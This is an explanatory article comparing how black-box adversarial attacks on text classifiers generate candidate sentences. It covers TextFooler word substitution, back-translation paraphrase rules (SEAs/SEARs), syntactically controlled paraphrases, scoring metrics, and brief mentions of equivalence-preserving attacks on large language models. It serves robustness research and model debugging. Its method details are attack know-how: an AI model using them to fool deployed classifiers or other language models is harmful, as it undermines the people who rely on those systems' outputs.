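# How black-box attacks on text classifiers generate candidate sentences: paraphrase, latent-space and learned-distribution search compared

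## What a black-box attack on a text classifier searches, and how it is scored

A text classifier assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review, or "sports" or "business" for a news story. An adversarial example is a rewritten input that keeps the original's meaning, or at least its true label, but that the classifier labels incorrectly. Researchers look for adversarial examples to find out how easily classifiers fail and to train better classifiers. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights of the classifier under attack, called the victim classifier, and can only submit texts and use the answers it returns.

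*Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) gives an example from the review site Yelp. A customer wrote that it is "really hard to find a good cup of coffee in the states" and called one cappuccino the best since Italy. A classifier built on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to such tasks, correctly labelled the review positive. The attack rewrote the review to say that it is "quite challenging to find a quality cup of coffee in the United States" and that the cappuccino was "the finest" since Italy. The same classifier labelled this version negative, although any reader would still see it as positive.

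### The problem in formal terms

Write $F$ for the victim classifier, $x$ for a text that it classifies correctly, and $S(x)$ for a set of sentences close in meaning to $x$. The attacker wants a sentence $x^*$ such that

$$x^* \in S(x) \quad \text{and} \quad F(x^*) \neq F(x).$$

The attack succeeds here if the classifier assigns any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, which is the same requirement when there are only two labels.

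An attack has three parts. The search space is the set of candidate sentences that the attack can reach from a given original. The search method chooses among the candidates or moves from one to the next. The acceptance constraint is a test that a candidate must pass, such as a minimum similarity to the original. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software toolkit for running such attacks, divides the work slightly differently, with a transformation that produces the candidates and a goal function that checks whether the label has flipped. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) treats the constraint as part of the search space, so $S(x)$ contains only candidates that the transformation can produce and that satisfy every constraint. Under that definition, loosening a constraint enlarges the space and gives the attack more chances to flip the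 label.

These spaces are too large to search in full. If a text has $W$ words and each word has $T$ possible substitutes, there are $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions. For twenty words with ten substitutes each, that is about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$.

The choice of search space can matter more than the search method. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with one greedy method, which tries every single-word change, keeps the best and repeats. It succeeded on 39.5% of reviews when the substitutes were neighbours in a space of word vectors and had to pass several similarity tests. It succeeded on 63.2% with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, and on 93.2% with substitutes from another database, HowNet. Changing the search method within any one of these spaces changed the success rate by at most about 24 points. A high success rate may therefore come from a good search method or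 from an easy set of candidates, and the space has to be held fixed to tell which.

Searches also differ greatly in how many queries they need. In the HowNet space, particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of candidates at once, reached 96.6% but needed about 62,000 queries per review. A simple method that ranks the words by importance and replaces them in that order reached 92.3% with 344 queries.

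### Why text is harder than images

Research on adversarial examples began with images, where an attacker can change each pixel's value by an amount too small for the eye to notice. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, explain that this method does not carry over to text because pixel values are continuous and words are discrete. There is no word halfway between "good" and "great", for example. Classifiers turn words into vectors of numbers internally, but an attacker who slightly changes such a vector usually gets one that corresponds to no word.

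Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different sequences of text are never indistinguishable, so the image-research standard of indistinguishable changes has no direct counterpart in text. Attackers on text try to preserve meaning instead, but changing one word can alter it. Deleting a "not" can turn praise into complaint, and replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" turns a compliment into an insult. When the meaning changes, the classifier may be right to change its label, in which case the attacker has exposed no error.

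### What the attacker gets back from a query

Black-box settings differ in how much the attacker learns from each query. Suppose the attacker submits the coffee review. In the blind setting, the attacker sees no output and has to guess which rewrite will work. In the decision-based setting, the classifier returns only the predicted label, "positive". In the score-based setting, it returns a probability for each class, such as 0.90 for positive and 0.10 for negative.

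Now suppose that a first rewrite brings these figures to 0.55 and 0.45. The label is still "positive", so a decision-based attacker learns only that the rewrite failed. A score-based attacker learns that it nearly worked. Moraffah and Liu turn the probabilities into a loss, a single number for the attacker to push down:

$$\text{loss} = \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}}\right)$$

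Here $p_{\text{right}}$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class for the rewrite, and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the probability it assigns to the most likely wrong class. With natural logarithms, the loss in the example drops from 2.20 to 0.20. It reaches zero when a wrong class becomes as probable as the correct one.

Moraffah and Liu call the score-based setting the most common in practice and give Microsoft's Azure service as an example. Researchers still publish new attacks for the decision-based, or "hard-label", setting, such as *OASIS* (2026). An attacker who receives probabilities can ignore them and run a decision-based attack, but one who receives only labels can't run a score-based attack. Researchers comparing attacks therefore have to state what feedback each one used.

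### Replacing words and rewriting sentences

Word-level attacks replace individual words and keep the sentence's structure, while sentence-level attacks generate a whole new sentence, often with a different structure. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla-language models, also distinguishes between editing single tokens (words or pieces of words) and regenerating the sentence, for instance by back-translation (translating it into another language and back). Attacks that draw candidates from paraphrases, a latent space or a learned distribution all work at the sentence level. Moraffah and Liu compare their attack's success rates only with those of other sentence-level attacks, but compare its number of queries with that of a word-level attack.

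The standard word-level attack is TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It deletes each word in turn, records how far the probability of the correct label falls, and uses the results to rank the words by importance, leaving out function words such as "the". For the top word, it collects up to 50 synonyms, which are the nearest neighbours in word vectors built for finding synonyms, and keeps those with the same part of speech. It tries each one in the sentence and discards any that lowers the sentence's similarity score with the original too far. If any remaining substitutes flip the label, the attack ends with the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the substitute that most reduces the probability of the correct label and goes on to the next word. For example, changing "Perfect performance by the actor"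 to "Spotless performance by the actor" moved a BERT classifier from 99% positive to 100% negative.

On Yelp reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 97.0% to 6.6%, changing 13.9% of the words and using 827 queries per review on average. Jin and colleagues consider the ranking of words by importance crucial. When they replaced words in random order, with the share of altered words held constant, BERT's accuracy on short movie reviews fell only to 68.3%, against 11.5% with the ranking. Yoo and colleagues let a random-order search continue until it had tried every word. Against BERT on reviews, it came within 20 points of the ranked version in every search space and sometimes matched it. The ranking seems to help mainly by keeping the number of edits small.

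### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack produces a misclassified rewrite. Some papers report the classifier's accuracy after the attack instead, and one figure gives the other:

$$\text{success rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after the attack}}{\text{accuracy before the attack}}$$

TextFooler's Yelp result corresponds to a success rate of 93.2%. This figure depends heavily on which rewrites the attacker accepts. When Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened its similarity and grammar constraints to match human judgment, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

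Because of this, papers report a similarity score next to the success rate. The most common one comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that converts any English sentence into a vector of 512 numbers. Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, compare two sentences by the angle between their vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}\right)$$

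Attacks often use the cosine similarity, the fraction inside the brackets, directly. A cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.67 on the angular scale, so the two scales are not interchangeable. Similarity scores from the more accurate version of the encoder had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on a standard test set of sentence pairs.

BERTScore compares sentences token by token. A model such as BERT gives every token a vector that depends on the words around it, and each token is then paired with its closest match in the other sentence. Suppose that the original has $n$ tokens and the rewrite $m$, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the vector of the original's $i$-th token and that of the rewrite's $j$-th. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, then define

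$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{i} s_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Recall, $R$, is low if something in the original has no good match in the rewrite. Precision, $P$, is low if the rewrite contains something that the original lacks. An optional weighting makes rare words count for more. BERTScore was designed to recognise paraphrases, which older scores based on shared word sequences can miss. When the original is "people like foreign cars", those scores rank "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Raw BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range, so there is also a rescaled version, $(R - b)/(1 - b)$, where $b$ is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If $b$ were 0.8, a raw score of 0.9 would become 0.5.

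Perplexity measures fluency. It is low when a language model, usually GPT-2 in this literature, assigns high probability to each next word of a sentence, and high when the wording is odd. It does not measure whether two sentences mean the same thing. For example, "I loved the film" and "I hated the film" are both fluent but have opposite meanings.

An attack succeeds only if the rewritten text is valid, meaning that human readers still give it the original's true label. None of the numbers above measures this. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), which surveyed 378 people on the output of nine word-level attacks, distinguishes validity from naturalness, the impression that a human wrote the text. A rewrite can have either without the other. Jin and colleagues tested validity by asking human judges to label a shuffled mix of originals and rewrites. For movie reviews, the labels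 of original and rewrite agreed in 92% of cases. Because such tests are slow and expensive, most papers rely on automatic similarity scores, which are imperfect substitutes.

### The datasets

Five English datasets recur in the experiments:

- AG News: titles and short descriptions of news articles on four topics (world, sports, business, science and technology), with 120,000 training and 7,600 test items, assembled by Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*.
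- Yelp: customer reviews from the same paper, sorted into negative and positive by their star ratings, with 560,000 for training and 38,000 for testing.
- IMDB: strongly positive or negative film reviews, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, from Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*.
- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank: 11,855 sentences in which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues provide sentiment labels for 215,154 separate phrases.
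- SNLI: 570,152 sentence pairs from Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, where the classifier must say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

In the samples that Jin and colleagues attacked, IMDB reviews averaged 215 words, Yelp reviews 152, AG News items 43, and SNLI sentences 8. A sentence-level attack on an IMDB review must therefore rewrite a whole document while keeping it coherent.

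### Sentences as points in a space

Two of the three approaches to generating candidates avoid working on the words directly. They rely on a pair of neural networks. An encoder turns a sentence into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A decoder does the reverse and produces a sentence from a vector. The latent space is the space of all the vectors that the decoder can take as input, and each sentence has a position in it, much as a town has a position on a map. (The Universal Sentence Encoder is only the first half of such a pair: it gives a sentence a position, but offers no way back from a position to a sentence.)

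If training has gone well, neighbouring points in the latent space decode to similar sentences. An attacker can then encode the original as a vector $z$, add a small displacement $\delta$, decode $z + \delta$ and submit the result to the victim classifier. Unlike a change of words, the displacement can be as small as the attacker likes. But the output is still words, so a tiny step may leave the sentence unchanged and a slightly longer one may alter several words at once. How well neighbouring points preserve meaning depends on the model. The two kinds used here, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs), learn their latent spaces by different training methods.

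Researchers have argued for three sources of candidate sentences. Some use paraphrasing systems, or replacement rules drawn from paraphrases, because a paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning. Others use GANs and decode points near the original sentence in the latent space, so that candidates stay natural and similar to the original without hand-written rules. Moraffah and Liu use a VAE to learn a probability distribution over sentences, because the classifier's probabilities can then guide small adjustments to the distribution's parameters, which isn't possible with a set of separate sentences.

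## Paraphrases by back-translation, and the replacement rules drawn from them

In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) use a paraphrasing system to generate candidates, to help developers find a model's errors before they release it. They count a changed prediction as a bug only if the candidate means the same as the original sentence, so their method tests every candidate for equivalence.

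Ribeiro and colleagues' first example is a question-answering system that reads a paragraph about teachers accused of misconduct. The system correctly answered "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct" to the question "What has been the result of this publicity?". Changing "has" to "haL", or "What has" to "What's", made it answer "teacher misconduct" instead. Ribeiro and colleagues look for errors like the one caused by the contraction, because real users write that way, whereas the misspelling makes the question nonsensical.

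They call a rewrite a semantically equivalent adversary (SEA) if it flips the label and passes the equivalence test. $\text{SEA}(x, x')$ is 1 if $x'$ is an SEA for the original $x$, and 0 otherwise. The equivalence test is the difficult part.

### Scoring a paraphrase by translation

If two English sentences have the same French translation, they probably mean the same. Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata (2017), in *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation*, turned this idea into a probability. Their system translates an English sentence $x$ into another language, called the pivot, and keeps the $K$ most probable translations $y_1, \dots, y_K$. It then translates all of them back together, choosing each next English word $w$ from a weighted average of what the separate translations suggest:

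$$P(w \mid x, \text{words so far}) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(y_i \mid x)\, P(w \mid y_i, \text{words so far})$$

The system rescales the weights $P(y_i \mid x)$ to add up to 1. With two pivot languages, it averages the two results. It multiplies the probabilities of successive words to get $P(x' \mid x)$, the probability of the whole paraphrase.

Using many translations helps because any one of them may lose part of the original's meaning. Mallinson and colleagues compared their probabilities with human ratings of paraphrase pairs. Depending on the languages, the correlation rose from between 0.29 and 0.34 with a single translation to between 0.46 and 0.53 with 200.

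Ribeiro and colleagues trained translation models on 2 million sentence pairs for Portuguese and 1 million for French. In their conference slides, they translate "Good movie!" into Portuguese ("Bom filme!") and French ("Bon film!"), then back into English. It comes back as "Good movie" with probability 0.35, "Good film" with 0.34, "Great movie" with 0.1 and "Movie good" with 0.001. The last figure is low because a translation model also learns what normal English looks like. Similarity scores computed from sentence vectors, by contrast, do not explicitly penalise unnatural sentences.

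### Making scores comparable between sentences

The raw probabilities cannot be compared from one original to another. All the possible paraphrases of a sentence, including the sentence itself, share a total probability of 1, so a sentence with many good paraphrases gives each of them a small share. In the slides, the one-word text "good" comes back as "good" with probability 0.7, "great" with 0.2 and "excellent" with 0.05. "Great" thus has twice the probability of "Great movie", although both replace "good" with "great". Ribeiro and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the probability that the original comes back unchanged:

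$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

(This $S$ takes two sentences and gives a number, unlike the search space $S(x)$.) "Great movie" now scores $0.1/0.35 = 0.29$, "great" scores $0.2/0.7 = 0.29$, and "good film" scores 0.97.

A candidate counts as equivalent if its score is at least a threshold $\tau$. Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers judge a set of candidate adversaries, then chose the threshold that best separated accepted from rejected candidates, $\tau = 0.0008$. A paraphrase can therefore be 1,250 times less probable than the original and still pass. With the figures on the slides, which may be only illustrative, even "Movie good" would pass, with a score of about 0.003.

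The score also has a weakness that a stricter threshold would not fully fix. *Principled Paraphrase Generation with Parallel Corpora* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) shows that back-translation can give a high score to two sentences that merely share an ambiguous translation. "He will go to school" and "She will go to school" can both become "Irá a la escuela" in Spanish, which leaves out the pronoun. Portuguese can leave it out too, but French marks the difference. Suppose the Portuguese route returns "he" and "she" equally often and the French route always returns "he". Averaging the two gives "he" 0.75 and "she" 0.25, so the wrong sentence scores 0.33, far above the threshold.

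Ormazabal and colleagues also split the paraphrase probability into two factors:

$$P(x' \mid x) = P(x') \sum_{y} \frac{P(y \mid x)\,P(y \mid x')}{P(y)}$$

The sum measures how much the two sentences share translations. The factor $P(x')$ is the probability of the paraphrase as an English sentence, regardless of the original. It lowers the score of an unnatural sentence, but it also raises the score of a candidate that uses more common words. This is consistent with the bias towards common terms that Ribeiro and colleagues report in their own scorer.

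Ribeiro and colleagues divide by the probability of recovering the original sentence from its own translation. Dividing by the probability of recovering the candidate from its own translation would cancel $P(x')$. In *NMTScore*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2022) tested a ratio of that kind on telling paraphrases from other sentence pairs in nine languages. Normalising raised the average result from 70.5 to 74.4, although accuracy in English fell from 73.0% to 72.1%. These results support normalising in general, but they don't show that the particular ratio Ribeiro and colleagues use works.

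Vamvas and Sennrich also found that translation-based and vector-based scores fail on different sentences. Compared with "Flights from New York to Florida", BERTScore rates "Flights from Florida to New York" higher (0.94) than the true paraphrase "Flights to Florida from New York" (0.89). A translation-based score ranks them correctly, giving the reversed trip 0.67 and the paraphrase 0.71. On a test set of such pairs, which share many words, translation-based scores were 10 to 15 points more accurate. Vector-based scores were better at recognising paraphrases with very different wording. An attack that tests equivalence by translation is therefore likely to avoid mixing up names and word order, but to miss paraphrases that change the wording more.

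### Searching the paraphrases

The translation system generates paraphrases with beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the most probable partial sentences at each step. The attacker submits the paraphrases to the victim classifier until one changes the prediction or the scores fall below $\tau$. For a photograph of a pink tray, a visual question-answering model answered "What color is the tray?" correctly. It answered "green" to four paraphrases, which were, from highest score to lowest, "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?", "What color is it?" and the ungrammatical "How color is tray?". Ribeiro and colleagues regard the first two as equivalent to the original, the third as close enough to be useful and the last as useless.

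The attack is decision-based, and a failed query does not help choose the next one. In a reading-group review of *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Nie (2019) describes the procedure as trial and error, less guided than gradient-based methods but applicable to any model that can be queried.

### From paraphrases to replacement rules

A developer may not have time to read hundreds of SEAs or see what they have in common. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore turn them into semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs), search-and-replace rules such as (movie → film). Applying a rule $r$ to a sentence $x$ replaces the first match to give a new sentence $r(x)$.

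The procedure first finds the shortest continuous stretch of words that differs between a sentence and its SEA. For "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?", this gives (What → Which). The procedure then adds the neighbouring words, as in (What color → Which color), and replaces some words with their parts of speech, as in (What NOUN → Which NOUN). Each SEA yields several candidate rules, some narrow and some general.

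The method then keeps a rule only if at least 90% of the sentences it produces count as equivalent to their originals under the translation score. The rule (What → Which) fails because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?", while (What NOUN → Which NOUN) passes.

The last step picks a set $R$ of at most $B$ rules for a person to read. The set should produce many SEAs with high scores, and its rules should not all break the same sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues express both aims in one objective:

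$$\max_{|R| \le B}\ \sum_{x} \max_{r \in R}\ S(x, r(x))\,\text{SEA}(x, r(x))$$

Each sentence counts once, with the score of the best rule that flips it. Suppose there are three rules and five questions, and the developer will read two rules. The numbers below are invented. Each is the score of a successful flip, and a dash means the rule does not flip the answer.

| Rule | What color is the tray? | What color is the jet? | What kind of floor is it? | Who is holding the baby? | What is on the plate? | Total |
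|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What NOUN → Which NOUN | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | – | – | 2.2 |
| color → colour | 0.9 | 0.7 | – | – | – | 1.6 |
| What/Who is → What's/Who's | – | – | – | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A greedy method first takes the "Which" rule, which scores 2.2. The "colour" rule would then add only 0.1, because the only question it still improves is the tray question, from 0.8 to 0.9. The contraction rule would add its full 1.1, so the greedy method takes it, for a combined score of 3.3. Choosing the two rules with the highest individual totals would have given 2.3.

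The "colour" rule lost most of its value once the "Which" rule was in the set. An objective is called submodular if the value a rule adds never increases as the set grows. Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. But if the objective is submodular and never falls when a rule is added, the greedy method always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

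### What the rules found

Ribeiro and colleagues mined rules for three models: one that answers questions about a paragraph, one that answers multiple-choice questions about an image, and one that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The percentages are the shares of initially correct predictions on validation data that became wrong.

| Rule | Task | Example after the change | Change in output | Flipped |
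|---|---|---|---|---|
| What NOUN → Which NOUN | Images | Which color is the jet? | gray → white | 3.9% |
| color → colour | Images | What colour is the tray? | pink → green | 2.2% |
| ? → ?? | Paragraphs | How long is the Rhine?? | 1,230 km → more than 1,050,000 | 3% |
| is → was | Sentiment | Ray Charles was legendary. | positive → negative | 4% |
| movie → film | Sentiment | Yeah, the film pretty much sucked. | negative → positive | 2% |

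Some rules point to a cause. The image model's training questions all began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how", so it had never seen one that began with "which". Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the trouble with "colour" comes from training data written mostly by Americans. (The 1,050,000 in the answer about the Rhine is the population of Cologne, which the same paragraph mentions.)

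Nie points out that these percentages don't show how many inputs a rule applies to. They are therefore not attack success rates. If only 2.2% of the questions contain "color", the "colour" rule causes an error every time it applies, but if half of them do, it rarely works. An attacker would want the success rate among matching inputs, whereas a developer may care more about the total number of errors.

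The sentiment rules also rely on a loose idea of equivalence. Swapping "is" and "was" changes a sentence's meaning but leaves the reviewer's opinion intact. Nie's reading group noted that linguists have no precise definition of equivalent meaning, and that in practice the method depends on what crowd workers accept.

### People against the automatic method

Ribeiro and colleagues compared their automatic method with people on 100 correctly classified inputs for the image task and 100 for sentiment. For each input, three crowd workers each had ten attempts, with immediate feedback, to write an equivalent sentence that changed the prediction, and then picked the one closest to the original. The automatic method's entry was its highest-scoring SEA. At least ten other workers rated each sentence from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning), and a sentence counted as equivalent if its median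 rating was 4 or more.

Across 300 comparisons per task, people succeeded in 34% of cases on visual questions and the method in 36%. On sentiment, people succeeded in 25% and the method in 26%. These differences are too small to show that either is better. When workers chose from the method's top five candidates instead of writing their own, success rose to 45% on visual questions and 33% on sentiment. The top five therefore often included a good candidate that the scorer had not ranked first.

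All these figures depend on approval by human judges, so they are not directly comparable with success rates based on an automatic similarity score.

People and the method also found different sentences, and in about a third of the comparisons only one of them succeeded. The method's rewrites differed from the originals by fewer characters than people's did, on average 6.2 against 18.1 for visual questions and 9.0 against 43.3 for sentiment. For example, the method changed "They are so easy to love" to "They're so easy to love", while a person changed "Also great directing and photography" to "Photography and directing were on point".

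### Experts against the mined rules

A second study tested the rules with 26 participants, who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. Nie remarks that linguistics students would have been better experts. The participants first wrote their own search-and-replace rules, saw immediately how many errors each caused, and chose up to ten. The instructions were to cause as many errors as possible without changing the meaning, with a suggested time of about 15 minutes per task. Participants then reviewed 20 mined rules per task and accepted those they thought preserved the meaning, though only the first ten they accepted counted.

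The rules that experts wrote themselves flipped 3.0% of correct predictions on visual questions and 3.3% on sentiment, while the mined rules they accepted flipped 14.2% and 10.9%. Combining both sets raised the figures only to 15.7% and 12.5%, so the experts' own rules added little to the mined ones. Reviewing mined rules also took less time than writing new ones, at 10.1 minutes against 16.9 for visual questions and 5.4 against 12.9 for sentiment.

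The advantage depends on the experts' review, however, because without it more than half of the rules for visual questions would have been false alarms. All 20 of these rules had passed the automatic 90% filter, but the experts accepted only 8.69 on average. For sentiment, they accepted 17.32. Rejected rules included one that turned "Where are the water bottles" into "Where is the water bottles" and one that replaced "on" with "in".

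### Retraining on the rules

Rules are easier to act on than single examples because a developer can apply them to the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues took the rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted, 4 for visual questions and 16 for sentiment, and applied them to the training sets. They added the altered examples to those sets and retrained both models. They then applied the same rules to validation inputs that the models classified correctly and measured how often the answer became wrong.

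This error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for visual questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment. Errors on the unaltered validation data changed little, from 44.4% to 45.7% for visual questions and from 22.1% to 21.3% for sentiment, which is within the variation from retraining with a different random start. Since the test used the same rules as the retraining, it shows that developers can repair known weaknesses with little effort, but not whether the retrained models resist paraphrases that no rule covers.

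### Limits of the search space

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that their translation models tend to keep sentence structure, so the search space contains few of the larger rewrites that people produce. They mention paraphrase systems that vary the syntax as a possible remedy. They also mention searching the latent space of a GAN, but object that a nearby point may not decode to a sentence with the same meaning.

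Translation-based paraphrasing was also inaccurate for long texts, so both the SEAs and the rules were limited to sentences. The sentiment classifier was trained on short film reviews and tested on single sentences from IMDB rather than full reviews.

The scorer's errors are the most serious limit for an attacker. The scorer penalises changes of preposition too little, so a person has to catch the bad paraphrases it misses. A developer can review 20 rules in minutes, but an attacker who generates a separate paraphrase for each of thousands of texts would have to rely on the scorer.

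### Later rules and later models

The three models in these experiments date from 2018 or earlier, and none was built on BERT. The sentiment classifier was fastText, a simple model that works from single words and pairs of adjacent words. The published code, *sears*, depends on 2017 versions of its software libraries, so it would probably need updating before it could mine rules from a current model.

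Other researchers soon tried replacement rules on newer classifiers. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) derived rules from word-level attacks on a small group of models, chosen so that the results would carry over to others. The paper gives three AG News examples made with these rules that fooled all 63 models in the study, including BERT and two of its successors. The rules use WordNet synonyms, which do not always fit the context. One rewrite has the House "contract" a budget instead of cutting it, and another changes the company name Nortel Networks to "Nortel Web". *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020) lists rules that changed one model's decisions and applies them to other models. The rules include (good NOUN → fantastic NOUN), but also (first NOUN → second NOUN), which changes the meaning.

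Some attacks that work on any input do not require the new text to mean the same as the original. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, put a fixed phrase in front of every review. Phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as little as 4%. By the standard of Ribeiro and colleagues, these failures are not clear bugs, because the phrase adds an insult that the reviewer never wrote.

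Larger models remained sensitive to harmless rephrasing. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) used a language model to rephrase questions about images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much newer image model, kept its answer under every rephrasing for a little over 60% of the questions. In one case it answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?".

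Simple fixed rewordings seem to do less damage. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tests eight ways of asking for an object's colour, which are similar to the changes in the 2018 rules. Across its three main models, a reworded question gave the same result as the original an average of 93.9% of the time, and all eight wordings gave the same result in 81.7% of cases. One larger model, InternVL-26B, averaged only 80% agreement with the original wording.

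Attacks on large language models also test for equivalence, but no longer with a translation score. *SECA* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) requires every rewritten prompt to be equivalent to the original. One language model proposes rephrasings, and a checker rejects any that add or omit information, or that do not both imply the original and follow from it. "She will go to school" should fail that check as a paraphrase of "He will go to school", even if the two sentences have the same Spanish translation. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) keeps the checker and extends the attack to open-ended answers, including a version that needs only the model's text output. *FLUKE* (2025), a robustness test for language models, still uses human review. A language model writes the altered inputs, and people then check whether the correct label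 has changed.

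## Paraphrases built to a chosen sentence structure

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that their translation models tend to keep a sentence's structure. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, think structure is the useful thing to vary. They argue that training data contain too few kinds of sentence, so a classifier may fail on an ordinary sentence with an unfamiliar structure. Their syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN) takes a sentence and a target structure and writes a paraphrase with that structure.

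In two rewrites of film reviews, back-translation replaced "frailty" with "weakness" and "ruthlessness" with "recklessness" but kept the word order, while SCPN changed the order, turning "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". Both rewrites fooled a sentiment classifier.

### Sentence structures as templates

A parser divides a sentence into nested phrases, called constituents. "She drove home." is a sentence (S) made up of a noun phrase (NP), "She", a verb phrase (VP), "drove home", and a full stop. The verb phrase in turn contains a verb and another noun phrase. Without the words, the whole parse tree fits on one line:

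`(S (NP (PRP)) (VP (VBD) (NP (NN))) (.))`

PRP, VBD and NN stand for a pronoun, a past-tense verb and a singular noun. A template keeps only the top two levels of the tree, here `(S (NP) (VP) (.))`. "The old man walked slowly up the hill." has the same template, although its full parse differs.

Comparing templates also shows how much a paraphraser changes the syntax. Iyyer and colleagues found that 28.7% of back-translated sentences had the same template as the original, and only 11.1% happened to match a chosen target. SCPN matched the target in 51.6% of cases when given a template and 64.5% when given a full parse. The measure is strict, because one extra constituent near the top of the tree counts as a failure.

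### How SCPN writes a paraphrase

The training data also come from back-translation. ParaNMT-50M contains more than 50 million English sentence pairs, made by translating the Czech half of a Czech–English corpus into English and pairing each result with the existing English sentence. Most systems trained on such pairs learn to stay close to the original structure. But many of the pairs differ in structure, and a parser can label the structures in every pair automatically, with some errors.

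For a pair $(s_1, s_2)$, let $p_2$ be the parse of $s_2$. The model receives $s_1$ and $p_2$ and learns to produce $s_2$. It writes one word at a time, updating its internal state $h_t$ at each step:

$$h_t = \text{LSTM}([w_{t-1};\, a_t;\, z_t])$$

An LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence step by step. Here it combines the previous word $w_{t-1}$, a weighted average $a_t$ of the vectors for the original sentence, and a weighted average $z_t$ of the vectors for the target parse. The weights change at each step, so the model can give the most weight to the part of the parse it is filling with words. When Iyyer and colleagues left out $z_t$, the model kept the original's template 38.6% of the time, more often than ordinary back-translation did.

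An attacker will rarely want to write out a full parse for every sentence, and the model did badly with templates alone. It lost the meaning and often produced short, formulaic sentences, apparently because it relied on the full parse to decide how long the sentence should be and how to order its clauses. Iyyer and colleagues therefore trained a second model to fill in the missing detail. Generating a paraphrase then takes four steps:

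1. A parser analyses the original sentence.
2. The parse generator takes this parse and a template and predicts a full parse for the paraphrase.
3. The paraphrase generator takes the original sentence and the predicted parse and writes the paraphrase.
4. Two filters discard the result if its n-gram overlap with the original (the share of short word sequences in common) is below 0.5, or if the similarity of their sentence vectors is below 0.7.

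Iyyer and colleagues set the two thresholds after looking at examples, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues fitted theirs to crowd workers' judgments.

The templates are the twenty most frequent in ParaNMT-50M. Each template produces one paraphrase, so each original sentence has at most twenty candidates, and fewer after filtering, while a word-level attack can easily have more than $10^{20}$. An attacker can try every template, so the attack's success depends almost entirely on how good the candidates are.

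### One sentence under four templates

Iyyer and colleagues show what SCPN makes of "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes":

| Structure requested | Template | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate clause first | `(S (SBAR) (,) (NP) (VP))` | when the time comes, you'll be a great thief. |
| Quotation | `(S ('') (UCP) ('') (NP) (VP))` | "you seem to be a great burglar, when the time comes." you said. |
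| Question | `(SQ (MD) (SBARQ))` | can i get a good burglar when the time comes? |
| Unsuitable structure | `(S (NP) (IN) (NP) (NP) (VP))` | look at the time the thief comes. |

They mark only the last as a failure, but the question also loses the original meaning. The original compliments someone on their burglary, while the question asks where to find a burglar. Moraffah and Liu object to preset syntax in general because it can change the meaning, and they use this to explain why paraphrase-based candidates had the lowest similarity scores in their tests. In a review, the change can remove the opinion. For example, "Is the film any good?" no longer expresses the praise in "The film is good".

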